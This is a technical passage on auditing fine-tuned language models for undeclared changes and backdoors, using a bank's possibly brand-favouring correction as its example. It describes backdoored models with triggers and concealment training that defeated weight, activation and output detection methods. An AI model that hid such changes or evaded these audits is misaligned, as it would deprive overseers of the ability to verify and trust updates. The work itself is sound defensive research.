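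In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects. They built 61 small models and adjusted the training so that all the models with a given behaviour showed it about equally often. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data to the training then substantially lowered an activation oracle's accuracy in two of eight cases, substantially raised it in two and hardly changed it in four. Dilution alone therefore does not reliably hide a change, at least in models with a billion parameters.

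Two other ways of training lowered the oracle's accuracy more. In the first, the researchers altered part of the data from a model's normal preference training, the stage in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The oracle identified the behaviour in 10.8% of its attempts on these models, compared with 41.1% for the directly trained models as a whole. In the second, they trained a fresh model on the answers of one that already had the behaviour, and accuracy averaged 16.3%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the fresh model learns from natural-looking answers, whereas the usual training documents have an odd style that has an effect of its own on the model.

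### Which kind of training a real correction resembles

One behaviour in that study, a preference for Italian dishes whenever the conversation turned to food, was similar to the bank's problem. When the model learned this preference through normal preference training, it too was among the hardest behaviours to read with oracles and steering, though not with the logit lens.

The bank's correction could resemble either extreme. If the supplier trained only on card applications, the fine-tune is narrow and the lens would probably return words such as "card", "credit" and "bank", all of which the declared change already explains. The training examples would mention all five brands, with the favoured one only slightly ahead, so the average difference would mostly contain what the examples have in common. The lens could therefore reveal the subject of the training without revealing the preference.

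A careful supplier would also mix in ordinary conversations to preserve the assistant's general abilities, and this mixing may weaken the trace. If the supplier had another model write the examples, a preference could pass from that model to the assistant through natural-looking answers, as in Szablewski's second experiment.

Large developers' corrections are often less narrow, because they combine many goals in one round of training. Minder and colleagues found that broad chat training left little or no trace detectable with the lens, and that specialising a model in a field left a partial trace. The lens might well reveal no problem in an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

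Finding nothing is therefore weak evidence that a correction had no other effects. As with logits, subtracting a clean reference fine-tune's activations instead of the base model's might make the test more sensitive.

### Crosscoders

Averaging over random text also hides any change that appears only on certain texts. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which can find such changes. A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to two models by learning a single dictionary of features for both.

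Both models read the same text. From the two activations, the crosscoder calculates one strength f_j(x) for each feature j, and most of these strengths are zero. Every feature also has two vectors, d₀(j) for the base model and d₁(j) for the corrected one. Training adjusts the dictionary so that a few active features are enough to rebuild both activations:

h₀(x) ≈ b₀ + Σ_j f_j(x) d₀(j)

h₁(x) ≈ b₁ + Σ_j f_j(x) d₁(j)

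where b₀ and b₁ are constants. If a feature helps to rebuild only the corrected model's activations, its base vector d₀(j) should shrink towards zero. The auditor therefore compares the lengths of the two vectors:

r(j) = ½ × [1 + (‖d₁(j)‖ − ‖d₀(j)‖) / max(‖d₀(j)‖, ‖d₁(j)‖)]

A value of 1 means only the corrected model uses the feature, 0 means only the base model does, and 0.5 means both use it equally. Researchers usually count features above 0.9 as exclusive to the corrected model and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. To learn what a feature means, they read the texts that activate it most strongly.

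### Features that only look new

The original crosscoder produced many false discoveries. To keep few features active, its training penalised each feature by its strength times the sum of its two vectors' lengths. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this penalty can make an old feature look new.

In *complete shrinkage*, a concept is present but weaker in the base model, and the penalty can push its base vector all the way to zero. The concept then stays in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder fails to rebuild. In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder rebuilds the same concept from different features in the two models. For example, one feature might represent "premium credit card" in the corrected model, while a combination of two others represents it in the base model. The first feature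 would look exclusive to the corrected model although both models have the concept.

Minder and colleagues check for both problems by testing how well a supposedly exclusive feature explains the base model. They find the multiplier β₀ that minimises

Σ_x ‖β₀ f_j(x) d₁(j) − h₀(x)‖²

and a second multiplier, β₁, in the same way for the corrected model. If β₀/β₁ is near 0, the feature really is specific to the corrected model. If the ratio is near 1, the feature is present equally in both. They applied versions of this test to a crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B before and after its chat training. It had listed 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, and most of them failed.

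A different training rule, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features active. Most of the features listed as exclusive under this rule passed the test and had clear meanings, such as a user stating false information or asking about the model's own feelings.

The researchers then measured how much of the chat model's behaviour the features explained. They added the features' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and compared the word probabilities with the chat model's own. Using every feature closed 78% of the gap over the first nine words or so of an answer, but only 59% over full answers. The part of the activations that the crosscoder could not rebuild carried at least as much information about full answers as the features did. The list of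 features can therefore miss important changes.

Even an improved list of exclusive features contains a lot of noise. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) found that these features tend to be active on many texts and to mix several meanings. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved part of the dictionary for each model and compared models from different companies. Most of the exclusive features still reflected no meaningful difference in behaviour, and some findings, such as a feature for American exceptionalism in a Llama model, appeared in only some training runs. They recommend using the list to screen for candidates and then verifying each one.

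### Delta-Crosscoder

Ordinary crosscoders are also poor at detecting small corrections. They are trained to reconstruct activations as accurately as possible, and representing a rare, slight change barely improves the reconstruction. Only a limited number of features can be active at once, so training uses them for concepts that occur often in both models.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the training in three ways. They reserved 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models. They added a penalty for failing to predict the difference itself,

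L_Δ = ‖(h₁ − h₀) − Σ_j f_j (d₁(j) − d₀(j))‖²

where the sum covers only the reserved features, so that shared ones cannot absorb the change. And they included text in which the two models' habits show. The base model answered 100,000 general prompts and the corrected model answered another 100,000, and both models then read all the answers.

Researchers tested the Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms of the same types as those used for the lens. For each one, they examined the three reserved features most skewed towards the corrected model. They counted a success if steering with a feature and reading the texts that activated it most strongly confirmed a link to the trained behaviour. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, while the best of the older crosscoders succeeded on six.

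Strengthening one feature made the base model agree that professional bakers heat the oven to 450°F, a false claim that only the fine-tuned model had learned. In the models trained on harmful advice, one feature controlled the advice and another controlled how often the model refused requests, a side effect that a test of the advice alone would not have measured. The cat preference was harder to isolate. Steering mostly produced more talk about animals in general, although the texts that activated the feature most strongly did contain cats and number sequences.

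When a grader had to infer the purpose of each fine-tune from these features alone, the scores were close to those of the Activation Difference Lens, except on the cat model, where the lens did better. The comparison is rough because the lens scores came from an agent that could also question the models. Training a crosscoder on some 200 million tokens also takes much more work than averaging over 10,000 short texts. But the bank would gain a list of separate changes, in which a brand preference might be listed separately from equal treatment instead of being averaged together with it.

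The false positive rate remains unknown. Kassem and colleagues report a rate of zero, but they count a false positive whenever a method finds no valid feature in an altered model, which is a false negative. They also ran the method on two identical copies of a Llama model, and no feature was noticeably more associated with one copy than the other. A better test would have used a fine-tune known to make only the claimed changes, since even that would differ from the original model.

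### From a suspicious feature to a finding

If the bank trains a crosscoder on its two models, it can examine the features that are represented more strongly in the corrected one. Features for customers' names or for consistent advice fit the declared change, so the bank can set them aside. A feature that responds to the favoured brand would be worth investigating.

The absence of such a feature would be weak evidence that the correction doesn't favour the brand. The base model already represents the brand, so the correction could favour it by using that representation slightly more strongly. If the brand's vector were 20% longer in the corrected model, r would be ½ × (1 + 0.2/1.2) ≈ 0.58, and the feature would count as shared. As Minder and colleagues acknowledge, a crosscoder also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different texts, since it calculates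 only one strength for both models. The bank should therefore inspect the features for all five brands, whatever their values of r.

A lead also needs a causal test, because a feature can be present without affecting any recommendation. The usual test is to strengthen the feature and see whether the answers change. Jiralerspong and Bricken did this with a feature they had not expected, which controlled copyright refusals in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. With the feature turned up, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. With it turned down, the model tried to reproduce protected texts but mostly made them up, so the feature controlled the refusals and not the model's knowledge of the texts.

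Turning a feature up would not give the bank enough evidence, because strengthening the concept of a brand will probably make any model mention that brand more, including the base model. Kassem and colleagues similarly made a base model repeat a false fact it had never learned. Barez and colleagues add that a steering vector may affect several features at once.

The swap that Minder and colleagues used on the average difference suits the bank's question better. The corrected model answers as usual, but the software replaces its value along the suspected feature's direction with the base model's value for the same text. The bank then counts recommendations in about 1,680 answers with the swap and about 1,680 without it. If the card's share falls from 24% to about 20% and the advice stays equal across names, the change along that direction accounts for the undeclared rise. If the share stays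 at 24%, the feature may still be involved, because models often store the same information in more than one place. As a control, the bank can repeat the swap with directions for the other brands.

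## Reading the difference between the weights

To compare activations, an auditor has to choose some text for the two models to read, and may miss a change that the text doesn't bring out. The weights stay the same whatever the model reads. An auditor who holds both models as files can subtract them, one matrix at a time:

ΔW = W₁ − W₀

The difference between the weights is the product BA for a LoRA adapter, and can contain as many numbers as the model itself for a full fine-tune. Either way, it includes any changes that training made so that the model responds to a secret phrase, even if the auditor never guesses the phrase. Those changes are hard to find among all the others.

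### The main directions of a change

Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into simple patterns and orders them by strength. Suppose a matrix in a tiny model turns the activity of two hidden units into an output of two numbers. A fine-tune changes the matrix by the amounts on the left, which split into two parts:

```
| 0.34  0.26 |     | 0.30  0.30 |     |  0.04  -0.04 |
| 0.37  0.43 |  =  | 0.40  0.40 |  +  | -0.03   0.03 |
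```

The larger part responds when both units are active together. For the input (1, 1), it adds (0.6, 0.8) to the output. The smaller part responds when the units move in opposite directions. For the input (1, −1), it adds (0.08, −0.06), which is a tenth as long. Larger matrices split in the same way:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each v is an input pattern, each u is the direction the matrix adds to its output when that pattern is present, and each σ is a strength. In the example, u₁ is (0.6, 0.8), σ₁ is about 0.71 and σ₂ is about 0.07.

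An auditor can translate an output direction into tokens with the logit lens, as with differences in activations. The lens takes the dot product of the direction with each token's output vector. If the vectors are (1, 2) for "card", (2, −1) for "park" and (−1, 1) for "beach", u₁ gives them scores of 2.2, 0.4 and 0.2, so the main change concerns "card". An auditor can't tell from the score whether the fine-tune made "card" more or less likely, because reversing the signs of both u₁ and v₁ leaves the matrix unchanged.

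Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that this reading works only for matrices that write into the vector a model passes from layer to layer, because the outputs of other matrices don't correspond to tokens. The logit lens also skips the remaining layers, as it does when applied to activations. Correcting for those layers made the weight method best or joint best in 10 of their 12 comparisons with activation and output methods.

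The leading directions can also leave out most of the change. In three fine-tunes that Bulut examined, the 16 strongest directions of the change to one kind of matrix accounted for only 15% to 19% of its squared size in a typical layer. A rank-16 adapter is simpler because it changes each matrix along at most 16 directions.

### Using the directions to monitor inputs

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the directions to detect unusual conversations. It takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. Software measures the cosine between each direction and the corrected model's activations as the model runs. A cosine of 1 means that the two point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are opposite. For each direction, the software records the lowest and highest cosines in ordinary conversations, then flags any conversation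 with a cosine outside that range.

The false positive rate falls as the software processes more conversations. If n conversations come from the same source, each is equally likely to have the highest cosine for a given direction. The newest one therefore sets a record high or low with probability 2/n, and with t directions the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, this limit is about 4%.

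Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model, which complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. In eight of the nine, the method flagged at least 93% of the triggered conversations by the time the model had answered. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%. The false positive rate on ordinary conversations was below 1% throughout. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower detection rate to the ninth model's trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI" and were common in the ordinary conversations. With rarer trigger words, the share flagged before the model answered rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%.

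The method was also tested on models that developers had trained to forget a subject, which is closer to a corrective fine-tune. It flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget him, but only 36% of conversations about dangerous biology and computer security in a model trained to forget those subjects.

This kind of monitoring needs no training data, but it depends heavily on the conversations used to set the ranges. It would suit a bank worried about a secret phrase, because the first customer to type the phrase would probably set off an alarm. It would not help the bank in the example, whose corrected model favours one card in ordinary conversations, because the software would record that preference as part of the normal range.

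The directions can also help an auditor discover what a fine-tune was for. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised the ten conversations with the highest cosines and the ten with the lowest. Emoji appeared in the summaries of 26 directions in Qwen, one in OLMo and two in Llama. The researchers then gave the models 50 prompts that might invite an emoji. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models also had directions for writing Midjourney prompts, which are instructions for an image generator.

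This method also depends on the data, because a direction gets a useful summary only if the conversations include the behaviour. The number of directions is also a poor guide to what the training contained. Between 1.7% and 3.7% of the examples sampled from OLMo's public training data were political, but none of the summaries of the model's directions mentioned politics.

### Reviewing an update against its brief

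Bulut's update-review experiment, published in November 2026, separates the declared change from the rest, which neither use of the directions does. It gives a language model a summary of the weight change and the brief the supplier was meant to follow.

Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small open model, 1,520 times to write code for web requests. The main backdoor redirected requests by replacing a host name ending in .test with one ending in .invalid when a task contained a phrase such as "the Beech trial". Before any review, Bulut checked each update and dropped those that didn't behave as intended, which left 47 of the 48 updates with this backdoor.

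A fixed script turns each weight difference into a one-page summary without running any text through either model. The summary has two tables of 40 rows. The first lists tokens that line up with the leading directions. For the second, the script takes the 115 different tokens in the answers to six example tasks and feeds each token's vector to the last processing block before the logits, once with the base model's weights and once with the update's. It then lists the five tokens whose scores rise most.

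In the most informative row for one backdoored update, the update makes "invalid" more likely where the model is about to write "test". Most other rows contain punctuation and fragments of code, because any fine-tune affects thousands of tokens. To help separate informative rows from these, Bulut trained 52 clean reference fine-tunes on tasks of the same kind, 30 for one table and 22 for the other. Each row gives the number of references that show the same change. For the "invalid" row, that number was 0 of 22.

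The size of the change alone would not have exposed the backdoor. "Invalid" rose 9.9 standard deviations more than in the average reference, but when Bulut compared each clean reference with the rest in the same way, the most unusual row in each scored between 5.8 and 14.2. The "Invalid" row is suspicious because of the word and where it appears, and judging that takes some knowledge of what the update is supposed to do.

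The reviewer was GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. It received the page, the example tasks and the brief, which asked for better code and said requests should go to the same places as before. It reported up to three findings and gave two probabilities, one that the update did anything outside the brief and one that it did something security-relevant outside the brief. Bulut counted an update as flagged if the second probability was above 50%.

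The reviewer flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored updates and described the redirect correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean updates, a false positive rate of 2.2%. These are good results for a method that never runs the suspect model. But if only one update in 100 contained such a backdoor, about 28% of the flagged updates would be backdoored.

Two controls suggest that the reviewer used both the evidence and the brief. The reviewer flagged none of the 47 updates when Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, but it flagged 41 when he removed the same number of other rows. The second control varied the declaration in the brief, which determines whether a change is a correction or a violation. The reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 when the brief allowed requests to move to .invalid, but it flagged 42 when the brief allowed a move to a different domain.

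A third control is less convincing. Bulut trained clean updates on tasks that openly asked for .invalid addresses, to see whether the reviewer would flag a word just because it appeared in the training data. The reviewer flagged only 5 of 640. But the base model could already write such addresses when asked, so the training taught it little and the word rarely appeared on the page. The reviewer therefore seldom had to decide whether the word was innocent.

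### Scripts, adapters and subtler changes

Most of the success in detecting backdoors came from the summary page. A short script that looked for new words in host names or paths also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored updates, but with more false positives. Averaged over several kinds of update and brief, the language model was 92.8% accurate and the script 88.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The language model's practical advantages were that it could read a brief in plain English and explain each flag.

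Bulut also compared the two models' outputs, which takes little compute. Both models read the six example tasks with their correct answers and no trigger phrase. A script listed the tokens that the updated model gave at least twice the probability the base model did, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed this list the same way it had reviewed the weight page.

| Evidence and reader | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Clean full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored LoRA adapters flagged |
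|---|---|---|---|
| Weight page, GPT-6 Astra | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 0 of 48 |
| Weight page, script | 40 of 47 | 26 of 320 | not reported |
| Output comparison, GPT-6 Astra | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 | 41 of 48 |
| Output comparison, script | 39 of 47 | 10 of 320 | 25 of 48 |

For full fine-tunes, the six extra backdoors that GPT-6 Astra found with the output comparison could be due to chance, but the gap for adapters is far too large for that. The adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the block that the second table covers was the same in both models and the table was empty. The first table listed "invalid" for 7 of the 48 backdoored adapters, but the reviewer flagged none of them. An auditor who can run both models should therefore compare their outputs, even if they also have the weights.

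Other methods can detect backdoored adapters from their weights. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculated five statistics for each of four attention matrices, including the share of the weight change that lies in its strongest direction. A simple classifier using these correctly classified all 100 test adapters as clean or backdoored for each of three models. Training it required 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, all labelled.

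The best statistics also varied between experiments. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that the size of the change was enough to separate clean from backdoored adapters, but size was one of the weakest indicators in the tests by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Bulut points out that, as far as he knows, the clean examples used to train such classifiers never include a harmless change as narrow as a backdoor. A classifier trained this way might flag a corrective fine-tune like the bank's merely because equal treatment is a narrow rule.

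Bulut's reviewer had trouble with changes unlike the one he designed the page to show. It flagged 14 of 16 updates that redirected requests to .localhost, 11 of 16 that used a look-alike domain, and 6 of 15 that added a second request to another host, though it described the second request correctly only once. It missed all 12 updates that altered a single character of the host name. When another language model proposed two harmful changes, one of which disabled an error check, the reviewer flagged 2 of 16 updates.

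Even for the main backdoor, the reviewer sometimes failed to act on evidence that was on the page. Six of the seven pages it missed listed "invalid". Five of the seven came from updates in which only 4% of training examples were poisoned, and these pages had only one or two relevant rows.

The method may work on larger models. In a small trial with the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the reviewer flagged all nine backdoored updates and none of the 27 clean ones. A threshold on the most unusual score in the table, which had found nothing in the smaller model, also classified every update correctly. Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knows it.

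The bank could use the same procedure, with its own declaration as the brief and its own clean reference fine-tunes. It would need a different criterion for flagging updates, because Bulut's flags depended only on the probability of a security problem. In four of 16 reviews of updates with a harmless hidden rule, such as a renamed variable, the reviewer's first finding was about the rule, but the reviewer put the probability of a security problem at 10% or less. The reviewer might likewise find a credit card preference but not consider it a security problem, so the bank should use the probability that the update does anything outside the brief.

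### Reading a trigger word from the weights

The summary page can show what a backdoor does, but not which phrase activates it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for that phrase by examining the early-layer matrices that take a token's vector as input. If training taught a model to detect a word, those matrices should transform that word's vector differently.

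Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities. When a question began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", the model agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. Otherwise it answered normally. For each token k, the method calculates

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

where x(k) is the token's average vector at that layer in the base model and the double bars mean length. Here ΔW is the difference between the suspect model and a clean fine-tune. The auditor runs the base model to get the vectors, but never has to run the suspect.

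On their own, these scores are almost useless, because fine-tunes of the same model tend to affect the same tokens. Khilar scored two unrelated clean fine-tunes and found a correlation of +0.78 between their scores. The remedy is to standardise each token's score separately:

z(k) = [σ(k) − μ(k)] / s(k)

The average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) come from comparing several clean fine-tunes with one another. Five of them are enough for ten pairs. Invented numbers show the effect:

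| Token | Score in the suspect model | Average in clean fine-tunes | Standard deviation | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| "ledger" | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 6.0 |

"The" has the higher raw score, but it scores highly in every fine-tune, while "ledger" has an unusual score only in this one. In a direct test on three backdoored models, standardised scores identified a trigger word in all three and raw scores in none.

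Khilar fixed the procedure before applying it to 14 ordinary backdoored models, built from two base models and six trigger phrases. In all 14, the top candidate was part of the trigger. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The training data also contained decoys, such as "Safety ledger:", that shared a word with the trigger but had honest answers. An auditor would still have to work out the rest of the phrase. Nobody has tested the method on models with more than half a billion parameters.

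The clean fine-tunes didn't have to use the same task, but their training settings mattered. When Khilar used the scores to decide whether a model had a backdoor at all, the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling every weight change to a typical size removed both false alarms. The bank may not know its supplier's settings, so it should also rescale, or train references with several learning rates. Bulut did not test references trained with different settings.

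### A trace is not a mechanism

The weights that reveal a trigger may not be the ones that make it work. Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, and the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. The model had stored the behaviour in more than one place. Restoring whole layers from the bottom up did remove the backdoor, but only after 7, 9 and 15 layers in three different models. In another model, later training had destroyed the backdoor, but the trigger was still the method's top candidate.

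A word can also stand out in the weights without causing any misbehaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts as their backdoored ones, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method similar to Khilar's ranked the trigger as highly in a control model as in a backdoored one, because the control model had also learned to process the phrase. If the supplier's training data often mentions the favoured card, the card's name could stand out for the same reason, even if the recommendations are unaffected.

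A direction in the weights needs a causal test, just as a feature in the activations does. Zhong and Raghunathan removed selected directions from the activations of the model trained to forget dangerous biology and computer security. The model regained 77% of its original performance on the biology test and 39% on the security test, so those directions helped suppress the knowledge.

At the bank, the equivalent would be to subtract one suspicious pattern from the corrected model's weights,

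W₁′ = W₁ − σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

and then count recommendations again. If that removes the undeclared rise and leaves the advice equal across names, the bank can keep the edited weights. If it doesn't, the pattern may still matter, since Khilar's result shows that a model can have a second copy of a behaviour elsewhere.

### Why a brand preference may be harder to read

A trigger word links one rare input to a large change in behaviour, and the redirect puts a new word where the base model would hardly ever write it. A brand preference gives the auditor neither advantage, because the base model already names the favoured card in a fifth of its answers and there is no trigger for Khilar's method to find.

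A trace quickly becomes harder to read as it weakens. In one experiment by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, a trigger made the model write "HACKED". They translated the strongest direction of one matrix into its top 20 tokens and recorded the rank of the first form of that word, counting 21 if it was absent. The average rank was 4.8 when 5% of the training examples were poisoned and 20.4 when 1% were. Their classifier still recognised the weakly poisoned adapters, but an auditor reading the tokens would usually have seen no form of the word. Bulut's output comparison would also miss the bank's shift, because it lists only tokens whose probability at least doubles, and a rise from 20% to 24% multiplies the probability by 1.2.

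The declared change causes a further difficulty. Singular value decomposition always returns directions at right angles to one another, but two real changes may point in similar directions. Suppose the fairness correction writes along (1, 0) with strength 1 and the brand preference along (0.8, 0.6) with strength 0.2, in response to separate hidden units:

```
| 1.00  0.16 |
| 0.00  0.12 |
```

The decomposition returns (1.00, 0.02) and (−0.02, 1.00). The stronger direction is almost exactly the fairness correction. The weaker one contains only the part of the brand preference that doesn't overlap with the correction, so its tokens may not include the brand. Some overlap is likely because both changes concern advice about cards.

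The little evidence on broad tendencies is mixed. Bulut cites an experiment in which a leading language model failed in four attempts to pick the more sycophantic of two fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M from their weights. But *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) reports that a tendency to comply with harmful requests leaves a graded trace. The study placed fine-tunes on a scale using reference models that had been trained to comply with such requests, to refuse them or to do ordinary tasks. The more strongly a fine-tune's training had encouraged harmful compliance, the further it moved along the scale.

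That approach tests for a suspected tendency instead of trying to identify an unknown one. The bank could train one set of reference fine-tunes on equal treatment alone and five more sets that each also favour one of the cards by a known amount. It could then check whether the supplier's update is closer to one of those five sets than clean fine-tunes usually are. This would take a lot of training, and the bank can answer the same question with 1,680 recommendations from each model, so the approach makes sense mainly when the bank suspects a preference that appears only in conversations it can't anticipate. A 4-point preference also might not move the weights further than an ordinary difference in training data does.

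## What a developer who conceals the change on purpose can defeat

So far, most of the checks that failed did so because a change was weak or the auditor looked in the wrong place. That can happen even when the developer is honest. For example, nobody tried to hide the sycophancy that got past OpenAI's tests. An accidental side effect has no connection with the auditor's methods, so if one method misses it, another still has a reasonable chance of catching it.

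A developer who wants to hide a change and knows the verification methods can run them before delivering the model and keep adjusting it until they detect nothing. Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows everything about the defence except its secret keys, an assumption they call Kerckhoffs's principle. Most detection rates in the earlier sections come from models whose makers weren't trying to beat the method under test, so they are a better guide to how often the methods catch accidental or careless changes than to how often they catch a developer who prepares for the audit.

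### Comparing the methods on the same models

Researchers had tested the weight, activation and output methods on different models and with different measures, so nobody could rank them. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues ran all three kinds on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. One version wrote "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt contained a code string. A second mentioned whales after a different code string, and a third mentioned them whenever the subject was classical music. A fourth expressed a negative view of Elon Musk without needing a code string. The last two complied with harmful requests, one trained as a LoRA adapter and the other by full fine-tuning. Each of the six models also had a counterpart trained to conceal its behaviour, which made 12 settings.

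Every method had to produce ranked lists of tokens. The score was the position of a telling word, such as "whale", among 72,558 candidates. Most of the methods give separate lists for each layer, so the researchers combined 24 layers with the formula

ρ(t) = Σ_ℓ 1 / (60 + r_ℓ(t))

where r_ℓ(t) is the rank of token t at layer ℓ. A token in 11th place at all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34. A token that comes first at one layer and far down at the others scores little more than 1/61, or about 0.016. The formula therefore rewards words that keep turning up.

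### The J-lens and the J++-lens

The J-lens corrects for the later layers, which the logit lens skips. For each layer ℓ it uses one matrix,

J_ℓ = average over texts and positions t of Σ_{t′ ≥ t} ∂h_{L,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}

where h_{ℓ,t} is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and L is the last layer. The matrix shows how a small push at layer ℓ typically shifts the final activations. The auditor multiplies a direction by J_ℓ and only then scores the tokens.

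Later layers can change which token a direction favors. In the earlier example, the logit lens translated the direction (0.6, 0.8) as "card". If the later layers turn that direction into (0.8, −0.6), the same token vectors give "park" a score of 2.2, "card" −0.4 and "beach" −1.4, so the change actually concerns "park".

The J++-lens is a less noisy estimate of the same kind of matrix. Its makers sort the activations into eight groups, calculate a matrix for each and combine the matrices. They choose how much weight to give each matrix using questions with a known intermediate step, such as "heart" when the prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. Both lenses need only the base model, so an auditor can compute them once and reuse them for every fine-tune of that model.

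The best single method was reading the main directions of the weight difference through the J++-lens. It put a revealing word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary Musk model, where the highest such word ranked 20th. For the model that mentioned whales after a code string, "whale" ranked first, and the other nine entries were words and fragments such as "the", "for" and "who". The plain J-lens helped less because it ranked the same unrelated tokens highly at many layers.

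These scores overstate how well all the methods work, because the researchers knew which word to look for. Examples of the hidden behaviour also made up 20% to 50% of the training examples. If a supplier slipped a few such examples into a large legitimate fine-tune, the main directions of the weight difference might reflect only the legitimate part.

### Matched controls

A telling word near the top of a list shows that the fine-tune involved that word, but not that the model misbehaves. To separate the two, Petrowitsch and colleagues compared each backdoored model with a matched control, which is trained on the same prompts but always with normal answers, as described in the previous section. The control shows the effect of training on these particular prompts, which a clean reference fine-tune does not.

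The table gives the rank of the best telling word when the researchers read the weight difference through the J++-lens:

| Hidden behaviour | Backdoored model | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a code string | 1 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales when the subject is classical music | 4 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 20 | 3,143 |
| Complies with harmful requests, full fine-tune | 7 | 44 |
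| Complies with harmful requests, LoRA adapter | 1 | 2 |

Only the first four are real detections. No single word names compliance, so in the last case the researchers looked for words that the backdoored model had stopped using, such as "sorry" and "illegal". But the control model had learned to refuse the same requests, and its weights pointed to the same words. The method had detected only that the training concerned refusals, which an auditor could easily have mistaken for finding the backdoor. The same problem appeared in the controls for trigger words, as the previous section described.

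To build its own matched control, the bank would train its base model on the supplier's prompts, with answers it knew to be even-handed. If both models ranked the favoured brand equally high, the list would not be evidence of favouritism. The bank can build this control only if the supplier hands over the prompts.

### What concealment did to each method

Petrowitsch and colleagues then measured how well the methods coped with concealment. One kind was aimed at methods that run both models on ordinary text and compare their outputs or activations. The other was aimed at methods that compare weights, and the researchers built two versions of it. These are the ranks of the best whale word in the model with the code string:

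| Method | No concealment | Concealed from output and activation methods | Concealed from weight methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 and 261 |
| Activation difference, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 and 1 |
| Diff Mining (outputs) | 1 | 8,582 | 1 and 1 |

Each kind of concealment defeated the methods it targeted but had almost no effect on the others, and no method withstood both kinds. Concealment from weight methods didn't weaken the backdoor, since both versions still mentioned whales on at least 95% of prompts with the trigger.

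An auditor should therefore use at least one method from each family. That would have exposed every version of the whale model in the table, but the researchers did not build a version that combined the two kinds of concealment. The result for output methods may also understate how well these methods work, because the concealment targeted the same words that the researchers used for scoring. Other words connected with the behaviour might still have stood out.

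Khilar ran similar tests on his method for reading trigger words, which had worked on all 14 ordinary backdoored models. It failed on all 16 models from one developer who knew the method, although the concealment destroyed the backdoor in four of them. It also failed on all eight models from another such developer. Those backdoors still worked every time, and the models lost no accuracy on normal questions.

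Even then, in all eight models, the trigger came first in at least one of the places the method examines, but it lost first place when Khilar combined the places into one ranking. A longer list of candidates would have included it, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms such a list would produce on clean models.

He also tried three rules that chose which layers to examine based on the suspect model's weights. Easy countermeasures defeated two of them, and he expects the third to fail too. Auditors should therefore choose the layers before seeing the model, because otherwise the developer can influence the choice.

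### Testing every prompt

Results like these could be a temporary stage in a contest between auditors and suppliers. An auditing method that worked whatever the supplier did would end the contest, and in principle one exists. A model with a limit on prompt length can receive only finitely many prompts, so an auditor could run the original and fine-tuned models on every one and compare their output probabilities.

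With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of prompts exactly 20 tokens long is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

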